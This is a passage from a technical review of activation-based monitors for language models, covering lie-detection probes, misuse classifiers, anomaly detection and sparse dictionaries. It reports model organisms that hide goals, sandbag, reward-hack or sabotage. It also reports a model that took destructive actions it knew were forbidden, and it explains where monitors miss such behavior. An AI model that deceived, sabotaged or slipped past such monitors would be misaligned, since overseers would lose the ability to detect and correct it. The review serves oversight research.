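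A different probe kept more of the signal, though its balanced accuracy still fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied, and its training data includes that question. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

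False alarms can also become the main problem after a distribution shift. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to catch a fixed share of lies, up to 99%, and measured how many truthful answers the detectors flagged. When a detector was trained on one dataset and used on another, its false-positive rate could rise to impractical levels.

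More varied training data seems to help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth generalized to the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies. They also did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made the false answer the expected one. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on each, about as well as the best specialized probe.

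The largest test of this approach is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI. The team assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. In half of them, the assistant makes a statement that it has reason to believe is false. The team built about three-quarters of the collection by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to existing datasets.

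They then tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and a secret instruction to carry out a harmful one. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, filled in "Yes" and then "No" as its answer, and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. In one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. Of the steps taken after the sabotage began, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3, a large open model used as a text monitor. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the training set reached its full size of about 153,000 transcripts.

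This is the strongest evidence so far that manufactured examples can replace real ones. The roughly 80,000 positives are also far outside the range where a ready-made latent had the advantage. With that many, the error from estimating a direction is tiny, and a direct probe can use information that a dictionary would have discarded. The remaining risk is that real deception differs from all 28 groups of manufactured examples.

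The agents in this test still followed an instruction to misbehave. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each detector's threshold on the test data, which avoids the difficulty that made the Apollo probe fail. The probes target only false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes the same point about several earlier detectors, which their developers present as deception probes but effectively train as lie detectors. Such probes might miss a model that misleads its user with carefully chosen true statements.

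The evidence on hidden goals is more mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues. For five, the probe separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997. For the organism that deliberately fails at mathematics, the AUC was only 0.63, possibly because that model does not believe it has the goal until it sees an example of its own behavior. Simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying did about as well across all eight, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

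The eighth organism recommended a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When a user of the free version asked, it flagged 2% of the denials, no more than its false-positive rate. Perhaps the model does not represent itself as having the goal in that setting, in which case the denial is not a lie and the probe has nothing to detect. Testing before release could miss this kind of danger if the tests never trigger it.

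### Probes in production

Positive examples are easier to obtain for misuse monitors, because experts can write realistic requests for help with a cyberattack. For the Gemini monitors, Kramár and colleagues used attack prompts from cybersecurity experts and synthetic conversations that became malicious over several turns. They compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the same requests.

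| Test data | Direct probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long exchanges about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
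| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its overall error was slightly higher, at 2.6% against 2.0%, with wide error bars. Because attacks are rare, the overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. A monitor tuned with these weights will miss some attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms for ordinary users.

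Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.7% is high for a monitor that acts alone. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary short prompts, the probe would raise about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught.

A staged monitor reduces false alarms by sending uncertain cases to a stronger classifier. Kramár and colleagues used a probe with two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. These findings informed the probes Google put into production. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

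Anthropic has built a similar system to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers. The probe's scores are smoothed over neighboring tokens so that a single high score does not trigger an alarm. When the smoothed score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two.

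For a month, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which tests a system on live data alongside the one in use. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received, and the final score flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier examining every exchange. In 1,736 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness, and none found a method that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions.

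The two stages work well together partly because they make different mistakes. If two detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and err independently, only one harmless case in 10,000 triggers both, but if they err on the same cases, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. They also found that averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two language models.

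Google's and Anthropic's monitors both use direct probes, and both companies could produce many positive examples. Rakuten's detector for personal data is a dictionary probe in commercial use, but personal data is neither rare nor hard to imitate.

A flag rate of 0.05% still means up to 500 false alarms per million exchanges. That may be tolerable for misuse if attempts are much more common than one in a million. If sabotage occurs in one exchange in a million, reviewers would face about 500 false alarms for each true one and would need a further stage of screening.

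Staging also reduces the advantage of a ready-made latent, because a first stage only has to catch nearly all dangerous cases at a false-positive rate of several percent. In the earlier model, a difference vector computed from ten positive examples has a recall of 99.9% at a 5.5% false-positive rate, compared with 47% at a rate of one in a million. The latent's large advantage over this vector therefore almost disappears at the first stage, but a vector computed from three positives would still miss about one case in eight.

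This works only if the later stages can recognize the danger. A language model or a person reading the transcript can often tell whether an agent has deleted files it was told to keep. But two models can deny having a particular hidden goal in identical words when only one is telling the truth, and no reader can tell which from the words alone. For dangers like this, later stages that read only the text cannot remove the false alarms, so the activation monitor itself needs a very low false-positive rate. A well-aligned direction that needs few positive examples is then valuable again.

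## Dangers for which no labelled examples exist

A developer with only ten examples of sabotage at least knows what to look for. The main argument for unlabelled methods concerns dangers that nobody has thought of yet:

1. Models will sometimes misbehave in ways that their developers did not foresee.
2. Developers can train a supervised probe only for a behavior that they can name and illustrate.
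3. They can train a dictionary, or fit a model of normal activations, without naming any behavior.
4. Unlabelled methods can therefore catch dangers that supervised probes cannot.

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot unexpectedly told a reporter to leave his wife. That incident inspired one of the seven test sets that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They kept seven kinds of failure out of a detector's training data and tested whether it still caught them.

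Developers need a named target to train a probe, but the finished probe may also respond to behavior that resembles the target. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82.7% of the conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, although its training data contained no examples of this. It caught none of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. Labelled training therefore covers some unforeseen dangers but not others.

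Developers can train a dictionary without naming any danger, but to use it as a monitor, someone must decide what should trigger an alarm. Without labelled examples, the monitor can flag unusual activations, or a person or language model can read the descriptions of the active latents. These methods can catch a danger only if it makes the activations unusual or activates latents whose descriptions a reader would find alarming.

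### Faults that show only outside the kept components

Chemical engineers have long monitored plants for deviations from normal. A plant's computers record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates every few seconds, but only a few underlying events drive them all. Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, explain how to use this. Engineers compute the principal components of readings from normal operation and keep the first A of them. For each new set of readings x, measured from the normal mean, they calculate two numbers:

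T² = Σₖ tₖ² / λₖ, with tₖ = aₖ·x, summed over the components kept

Q = ‖x − x̂‖², with x̂ = Σₖ tₖaₖ

Hotelling's T² measures how far the plant has moved along its usual directions, relative to how much it normally varies along each. Q is the squared distance between the readings and their reconstruction from the kept components. Kourti and MacGregor explain that an entirely new kind of event increases Q because it moves the readings away from the space those components span.

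The earlier pair of inputs with correlation 0.96 can represent readings from two temperature sensors in the same reactor. The kept component is their sum, with variance 1.96, and the discarded one is their difference, with variance 0.04. If the readings are normally distributed, 1% of them have a T² above 6.63, and 1% have a Q above 0.27.

| Event | Readings, in standard deviations | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
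| The reactor runs very hot | 3 and 3 | 9.2 | 0 |
| The sensors disagree | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

When the sensors disagree, each reading is only one standard deviation from its own mean, so an alarm on either sensor alone would not go off. T² is zero, but the readings lie seven standard deviations out along the discarded component, and Q is more than seven times its limit. PCR would drop this component, but a monitor that tracks Q can use it to raise an alarm, even for a fault that no engineer anticipated.

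Computing T² over every component would instead give the disagreeing sensors a score of 50. Kourti and MacGregor advise against this when there are many correlated readings. The last components are mostly noise, and dividing by their tiny variances turns trivial deviations into alarms. Q avoids this problem by summing the squared residuals without rescaling them.

Some work on language models nevertheless gives extra weight to directions with little variance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how activations change from one layer to the next. Inputs that trigger misbehavior stand out most in dimensions where this change normally varies little, so the method divides the change in each dimension by its normal standard deviation.

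*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is closer to Q, but uses a language model in place of the principal components. It fine-tunes a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. Since those prompts never trigger the hidden behavior, the reference model does not learn it. The difference between the two models' activations should be close to zero on harmless prompts and large when a prompt triggers the hidden behavior.

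A dictionary's reconstruction error can serve as Q only if the dictionary learned from normal activations alone. A general dictionary learns from a broad collection of text, which may include dangerous material. The better it represents a rare danger, the smaller the reconstruction error, and the monitor then has to use the latents to detect that danger.

### Modelling one class or separating two

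Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) needs labelled examples of at least two classes. It finds a boundary between them and assigns every new sample to one side. SIMCA (soft independent modelling of class analogy), which Svante Wold introduced in 1976, can work with a single class. It fits principal components to that class, then accepts or rejects a new sample based on its distance from the class centre within the component space, usually measured by T², and its distance from that space, usually measured by Q.

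In food testing, for example, pure olive oil is a class with common properties, but impure olive oil is not, because people can adulterate oil in countless ways. Strani, Cocchi and colleagues argue in *One class classification (class modelling)* that nobody can collect a representative sample of all inauthentic products. A discriminant method will still assign an oil with a new adulterant to one of its known classes, possibly the pure one. *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication* makes the same objection and compares PLS-DA with a version of SIMCA on a real example. Some newer versions of PLS-DA can leave a sample unassigned, but Strani and colleagues think these versions keep some of the original drawbacks.

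One-class models can be sensitive to small amounts of contamination. *Chemometric-Guided Approaches for Profiling and Authenticating Botanical Materials* describes an experiment in which Wallace and colleagues mixed the medicinal plant goldenseal with another plant. Q exceeded its 95% limit for pure samples even at 5% contamination.

A direct probe, like PLS-DA, can miss dangers it was not trained to detect. Suppose harmless activations vary with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the probe has learned to detect a danger that shifts them by 10 along one direction. A new danger that shifts them by 10 along a perpendicular direction does not change the probe's score, so the AUC for it is 0.5. A one-class model can detect the new danger because it measures distance from the harmless activations in every direction.

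But measuring every direction also adds up the noise from every direction. With 4,096 entries, the squared distance of a harmless activation from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The new danger adds only 100 to that distance, so the AUC is about 0.78 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is about 12%. A probe along the right direction would make almost no errors. If activations varied along only 20 directions and the danger shifted them along one of these, the one-class model would also be almost perfect. Detection without a named target is therefore much easier when normal activations occupy few dimensions.

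### Detecting anomalies in activations

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found that groups of similar safe texts occupy few dimensions. They trained dictionaries with thousands of latents on safe data and clustered the texts by their latents. In a typical cluster, between 18 and 41 principal components, depending on the model, explained 90% of the variance among the latents most often active there.

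They used this to build two detectors from about 206,000 safe examples per model. One measures the distance from a new text to the nearest cluster center, using only the most frequently active latents. The other adapts the dictionary to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error, much like Q. The tests covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table averages the results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

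| Detector | Unsafe labels in training | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |
| Reconstruction error of adapted dictionaries | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance to nearest cluster, on latents | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Mixture of normal distributions, on raw activations | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance, on raw activations | No | 0.893 | 48% |

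The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of T² over all components. The methods that use no labels work far better than chance, but the dictionary adds almost nothing to a mixture of normal distributions fitted to raw activations. The direct probe learned from unsafe examples, which would not exist for an unforeseen danger, so the gap between it and these methods overstates how much is lost by working without labels on such a danger.

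Chen and colleagues also prove that their cluster-distance detector can be estimated from a moderate amount of safe data, even with a very large dictionary. The theorem covers decisions about safe inputs, but they acknowledge that recall depends on how the unsafe inputs are distributed, which cannot be learned from safe data.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on a subtler kind of anomaly. They fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly for one group of named characters and by a faulty rule for another. The detectors learned from easy questions that the models answered correctly, then had to distinguish the two ways of answering on harder questions with new names.

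On Llama-3.1-8B, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUC of 0.741. A dictionary allowed a more direct measure of novelty, the number of active latents that had never been active on the trusted examples, which had an average AUC of 0.737. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers, so using the dictionary separated the examples in almost the same way as using the raw activations.

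The averages combine very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, Llama detectors had mean AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97. On judging sentiment, the mean was 0.53, although the model had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the activations for the two kinds of answering were very close together. Any method that relies on activations, with or without a dictionary, will miss a danger that hardly changes them.

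Feng and colleagues came closest to testing unforeseen dangers, because their guard model had been trained on other dangers but not on those in the test. They added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score, choosing the multiple without using any examples of the new dangers. With Gemma 2 9B and a 1% false-positive rate on familiar harmless conversations, recall changed as follows:

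| Failure absent from training | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

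The supervised model provided most of the recall, even on failures its developers had deliberately withheld. The anomaly score helped on every test set, but detection remained poor where the guard model caught almost nothing. Adding a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model raised the average slightly further, to 45.7%.

The gains may have varied because some test sets lay farther than others from familiar conversations in the model's activations. In the largest Qwen guard model, familiar safe and unsafe conversations lay mostly along a single line. Test sets far from that line, such as insecure code, had the largest relative gains. Sycophantic conversations lay near it, so they were hard to distinguish from familiar ones. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's activations can fail to separate inputs whose differences did not matter in its training. An unforeseen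 danger may depend on such a difference, in which case no measure of distance between activations would detect it.

Developers might also reduce the number of surprises by training on more kinds of failure, though this doesn't help reliably. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on all but one of the test sets, then tested them on the one left out. Recall improved substantially when the omitted set covered scheming or hidden tool use. On most other sets, the model did little better than a collection of separate guard models, each trained with one extra kind of failure.

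### Harmless novelty

An anomaly detector flags inputs that differ from its training data, whether or not they are dangerous. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the detector's training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. If Swahili made up 1% of a service's traffic, these false alarms would nearly double the total for a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate on everything else.

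Feng and colleagues reduced these false alarms by adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's harmless training data. The false-positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, which is still high, and recall on the dangerous test sets stayed at 44.8%. A company could do the same whenever reviewers recognized a burst of alarms as false, but every new language, product or fashion could cause another burst. Reviewers would also have to be sure that the added examples were harmless, because the detector would learn to treat any danger added by mistake as normal.

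Chen and colleagues had the same problem with two harmless collections that their detectors had not seen. Before any correction, the AUC of the cluster-distance detector fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model, so the detector often gave harmless new text higher scores than dangerous text. After they adjusted the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the harmless new data, the AUC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. The false-positive rate on the new harmless text fell from between 12% and 92% to at most 4.1%. The adapted dictionaries did even better and slightly outperformed a direct probe on all six models.

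The correction works because unsafe texts and new harmless texts gather in different clusters, so a few labels are enough to identify the suspicious ones. However, the labelled unsafe examples came from the same kinds of danger as the test, so the dangers in the test were no longer unforeseen. A new danger might fall into a cluster that had been marked as harmless based on the labels.

Detectors can react to harmless novelty, even an unfamiliar name. In an earlier version of the quirky-model tests, a single name identified each way of answering. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on almost every task. They suspect that the detectors had been responding to the unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning.

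### Would anyone notice the latent?

Descriptions of latents could help with this problem. A conversation in Swahili and one involving sabotage may both be far from normal, but a person who sees an active latent described as "Swahili text" in the first and "concealing evidence" in the second knows which to investigate.

For this to work, the dictionary has to represent the danger. As calculated earlier, training for reconstruction does little to encourage a separate latent for a very rare concept. But an unforeseen danger doesn't necessarily need its own latent. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would erase itself, the latents for manipulation and concealment represented familiar concepts but were active in an unusual situation. A new combination of common latents may be enough to arouse suspicion, which strengthens the argument for a general dictionary.

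A reader also has to look at the right latents. With 64 latents active on each token, a 2,000-token conversation contains 128,000 activations. Nobody can read all of these for every conversation, so someone must first decide which ones to display.

One option is to prepare a catalog of safety-related latents. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,758 of them for Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model. They chose four subjects in advance: pornography, politics, violence and terror. A language model rewrote queries on these subjects to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. The researchers included a latent if it was active on enough of the original queries and mostly inactive on the rewritten ones.

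A reasoning model then described each selected latent, using texts that activated it to different degrees. To check each description, Weng and colleagues had a model use it to predict where the latent would be active, then compared the predictions with the actual activity. The average correlation was 0.33 for the best of the three models that wrote descriptions. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activity, so many of the descriptions are rough guides at best.

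The catalog also depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. For the output of one component at layer 17, dictionaries with 20, 200 and 2,000 active latents per token produced 366, 1,160 and zero safety-related latents respectively. The one with 2,000 had by far the lowest reconstruction error. Weng and colleagues had deliberately included text about the four subjects in the training data, which should have helped the dictionaries learn relevant concepts. The catalog is a useful index of known subjects, but they chose those subjects and used contrasting examples to find the latents, so it does not test whether people would notice a danger outside the four.

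### Audits of models with hidden behavior

Auditing games test discovery more directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high training scores by unintended means (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

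Dictionary methods initially seemed to be among the best tools for this game. But Marks later reported that semantic search, which retrieves texts by their meaning, was also a good way to investigate the model's training data. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought, which reduces the need for a dictionary. However, semantic search requires access to the training data, and some behavior may develop without any text that describes or demonstrates it.

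Measuring how often a tool helps requires testing it on more than one model, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models based on Llama-3.3-70B. The models covered 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations about AI safety, and were trained not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, repeating this 16 times with each set of tools.

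With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The dictionary tool ran 50 general questions through the target model and listed the 50 most active latents on each token, after removing tokens whose latents had no common theme. This tool helped little on any type of model.

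The dictionary did help in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs without the dictionary and in eight of 16 with it, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

A dictionary's list of active concepts can suggest where to look without making it obvious what is wrong. In another case, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The dictionary tool listed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating.

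These results show only how much dictionaries helped one fairly weak investigator agent. A more capable agent might interpret the same clues better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool is presented to matter less as agents improve. The 50 general questions may also have failed to trigger behaviors that appear only in special circumstances. But other tools helped the same agent much more, so the agent's weakness does not fully explain the dictionary's poor results.

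In 2026, developers used internal features to audit their own models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists features in Claude Mythos Preview for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

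This kind of evidence is valuable when an action could have an innocent or a guilty explanation. A model that deletes the wrong files by mistake needs a different remedy from one that represents the deletion as forbidden and proceeds anyway. But a person or language model can often spot the reckless action just by reading the transcript. The cards are therefore better evidence that internal features help explain suspicious behavior than that these features reveal dangers that would otherwise go unnoticed.

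Neel Nanda concluded in 2025 that most of the interesting applications of sparse autoencoders are in discovery and generating hypotheses, but he was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus. Another participant in the same discussion compared dictionaries to clustering, which is useful for making partial sense of data, and questioned whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals. *AuditBench*'s results support that doubt, at least for the models and tools it tested.

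### Known mechanisms that data cannot isolate

Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from overseeing a known part of a model's thinking when no available data isolates it. He estimated that discovering unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value.

For example, a model might answer a question with what it believes, or with what it thinks the human believes. Let m be its own belief and h the belief it attributes to the human, each scored as 1 for true and −1 for false. Developers can label the answers only to questions that people can check, and suppose that on all of these the human and the model agree. Now consider any probe of the form

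score = c·m + (1 − c)·h

Since m and h are equal on every labelled question, the score is the same whatever c is, and more labels of this kind cannot determine c. On a harder question where the model believes the claim and the human does not, the score is 2c − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 as c goes from 0 to 1. A probe with perfect results in training may therefore report the human's mistake as the model's belief.

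A dictionary might have separate latents for the two beliefs, and a person could then build a monitor from the right one. Marks gives the practical example of an occupation classifier from which he and his colleagues removed the gender latents. He was not sure that a dictionary is useful for discovering such a problem, and was more impressed that it could help fix a known one. As far as he knew, the only other way to do this without data isolating gender was to design a network from the start to make its predictions through named concepts.

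A reader of the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often in practice, because interpretability takes considerable effort and developers could usually create the missing data with similar effort. In the example of the two beliefs, they could find questions that experts can answer but most people get wrong, and use them to determine c. Marks's answer depends on some structural obstacle to collecting such data, which may exist when the model has learned facts that no expert can verify.

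A dictionary still depends on what its training text contains. If two concepts always occur together in that text, the sparsity penalty favors a single latent for both. To get separate latents for the model's own belief and the belief it attributes to someone else, the text must include cases where the two differ, even if nobody has labelled them. A person must also see enough of these cases to recognize which latent is which. In principle, that person could label the same cases and train a probe.

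Marks's argument still plausibly applies, but more narrowly. A few clear cases from ordinary text, such as a story in which a character is mistaken about a fact, might be enough to identify a latent, even if they are too few or too unlike the target setting to train a reliable probe. The monitor would then depend on that latent still tracking the same belief on questions that nobody can check, with no labelled cases to confirm that it does.

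## Monitors that combine dictionaries and labels

Partial least squares (PLS) lies between least squares and principal component regression (PCR). In *Continuum Regression*, Stone and Brooks (1990) defined a procedure with one parameter, α, that gives least squares at 0, PLS at ½, PCR at 1, and other methods at values in between. Developers of monitors have a similar range of options, because they can introduce labels or knowledge of the danger into a dictionary at several stages.

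### One parameter from least squares to PCR

Continuum regression works as follows:

1. Choose a value of α and a number of directions, ω.
2. Find the direction c of length 1 that maximizes Cov(c·x, y)² × Var(c·x)^(α/(1−α) − 1).
3. Find the next direction in the same way, but require its scores to be uncorrelated with all earlier scores. Repeat until there are ω directions.
4. Regress the outcome on the ω scores.
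5. Repeat for many pairs of α and ω, each time predicting every example from all the others, and keep the pair with the smallest squared error.

At α = 0 the exponent is −1, and the criterion is proportional to the squared correlation, which least squares maximizes. At α = ½ the exponent is zero, and the criterion is the squared covariance, which PLS maximizes. As α approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the criterion selects the direction with the most variance, regardless of how it relates to the outcome.

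The earlier outcome y = 1.1x₁ − 0.9x₂, with inputs correlated at 0.96, shows what happens in between:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance of y that the first direction predicts | 100% | 99% | 44% | 36% | 33% |

Least squares is best here because the example has no noise. With few noisy examples it overfits, and a larger α can predict better. Stone and Brooks predicted accident rates for 13 stretches of road from nine possible predictors. Compared with always guessing the average, PCR with one component cut the squared prediction error by 65%, while least squares made it 13 times as large. For predicting the protein content of flour, the best α was 0.35.

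Predictors with nearly the best error were often almost identical, even when their values of α were very different, so avoiding bad values mattered more than finding the exact best one. Cross-validation put the flour predictor's typical error at 0.29 percentage points, but it was 0.45 on new samples. Stone and Brooks attributed the gap partly to differences in the flour's average reflectance. Tuning α on familiar data does not protect a predictor, or a monitor, from distribution shift.

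### Screening the inputs first

In 1924 Ronald Fisher had to explain a small number of crop yields using many more weather variables. As Stone and Brooks recount, he concluded that analysts must choose the variables without looking at the crop record, or their results would be prejudiced.

Supervised principal components ignores this advice. Bair, Hastie, Paul and Tibshirani published the method in 2006, after Bair and Tibshirani had worked on predicting patients' survival from the activity of their genes. CRAN, the public archive of software for the statistical language R, distributes a package for it. The steps are:

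1. Measure how well each input predicts the outcome on its own.
2. Discard the inputs that fall below a threshold.
3. Compute the first principal component, or the first few, of the remaining inputs.
4. Regress the outcome on the scores of these components.
5. Choose the threshold by cross-validation, and redo the screening in every round so that the held-out examples do not influence it.

With a threshold of zero, this is ordinary principal component regression. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 genes rise and fall with a process that affects survival, and 200 others rise and fall with a process that doesn't. The first principal component of all the genes will probably follow the larger group. With 100 patients, an irrelevant gene has a chance correlation with survival of around 0.1. If the 50 relevant genes have correlations near 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 will usually remove the larger group and keep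 the smaller one.

Screening fails on the kind of signal that PCR missed at Cardiff Airport. When y = x₁ − x₂, the inputs' correlations with y are only 0.14 and −0.14, so the threshold keeps both inputs or neither. If it keeps both, the first component is again their sum, which does not predict y.

The usual dictionary probe also screens its inputs but skips the compression. It can use a difference like the one at Cardiff if a single latent already represents that difference.

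### Training the dictionary on more of the danger

Developers can first use their knowledge of a danger when they choose the dictionary's training text. They need to find text in which the danger is common, but they don't have to label individual passages.

In the earlier comparison based on p × a², the dictionary left out a strong concept that occurred once in 10 million tokens and kept a weak but common one. Suppose that specialized text contains the rare concept once in 1,000 tokens, and that developers make such text a tenth of the training mixture. The rare concept's p rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the error from leaving it out rises from 0.00001 to 0.01. The error from leaving out the common concept stays near 0.004, so training now favors the rare one.

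*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes a general dictionary and continues its training on a small set of texts about one subject, such as toxicity. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) instead trains new dictionaries on medical text alone, with as many latents as some of Google's general Gemma Scope dictionaries. It reports that the new latents are more specific and easier to interpret than Gemma Scope's medical latents. These papers mostly evaluate dictionaries on measures such as reconstruction and sparsity, and better scores on those measures are weak evidence that a probe will detect a danger better.

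In the experiments with probes described earlier, further training on text from the right domain usually helped, but Google DeepMind's dictionary still did not match direct probes. To close the remaining gap, Smith and colleagues reset some latents to random values before the extra training, because they suspected that existing latents were already in use and could not adapt. This made no significant difference to the probes, and it may have made the latents harder to interpret. They recommend giving a general dictionary a little further training on conversations, without resetting any latents.

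The text format has to match too. Bricken and colleagues found that if a model's training data tagged the human and assistant turns, the texts used for the dictionary and for the classifier need the same tags.

A specialized dictionary is probably worse on other subjects, because its number of latents is limited and using more of them for biology leaves fewer for everything else. A company that watches for ten dangers might therefore need several dictionaries, which removes some of the advantage of training one and sharing it.

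### Dictionaries computed from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, computed a dictionary directly from labels. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs once. They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The dictionary has one direction for every value v of an attribute:

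uᵥ = (mean activation on sentences with value v) − (mean activation on all sentences)

To reconstruct an activation, they add the three directions that match the sentence's labels to the overall mean.

If an attribute has two values, dangerous and harmless, subtracting the harmless direction from the dangerous one gives the difference vector μ⁺ − μ⁻. A supervised dictionary is therefore a collection of difference vectors that together account for the activation.

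Labelling several attributes at once can remove an accidental cue. Suppose that danger adds a vector D to the activation and academic formatting adds F. If 20% of the dangerous examples and 80% of the harmless ones have academic formatting, the difference between the two groups' mean activations is D − 0.6F, and a detector that uses it will tend to give academic-looking requests lower scores. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares regression that predicts the activations from all the attributes together. In this example, the regression recovers D and F separately, but only if someone has already noticed the formatting and labelled it.

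The supervised dictionary worked well on the GPT-2 task. Makelov and colleagues edited an activation by replacing one direction with another, such as the direction for "Mary" with the direction for a different name. They compared the model's next word with the one it produced when they inserted the activation from a sentence that contained the new name. The words matched more than 80% of the time. With dictionaries trained on ordinary web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect.

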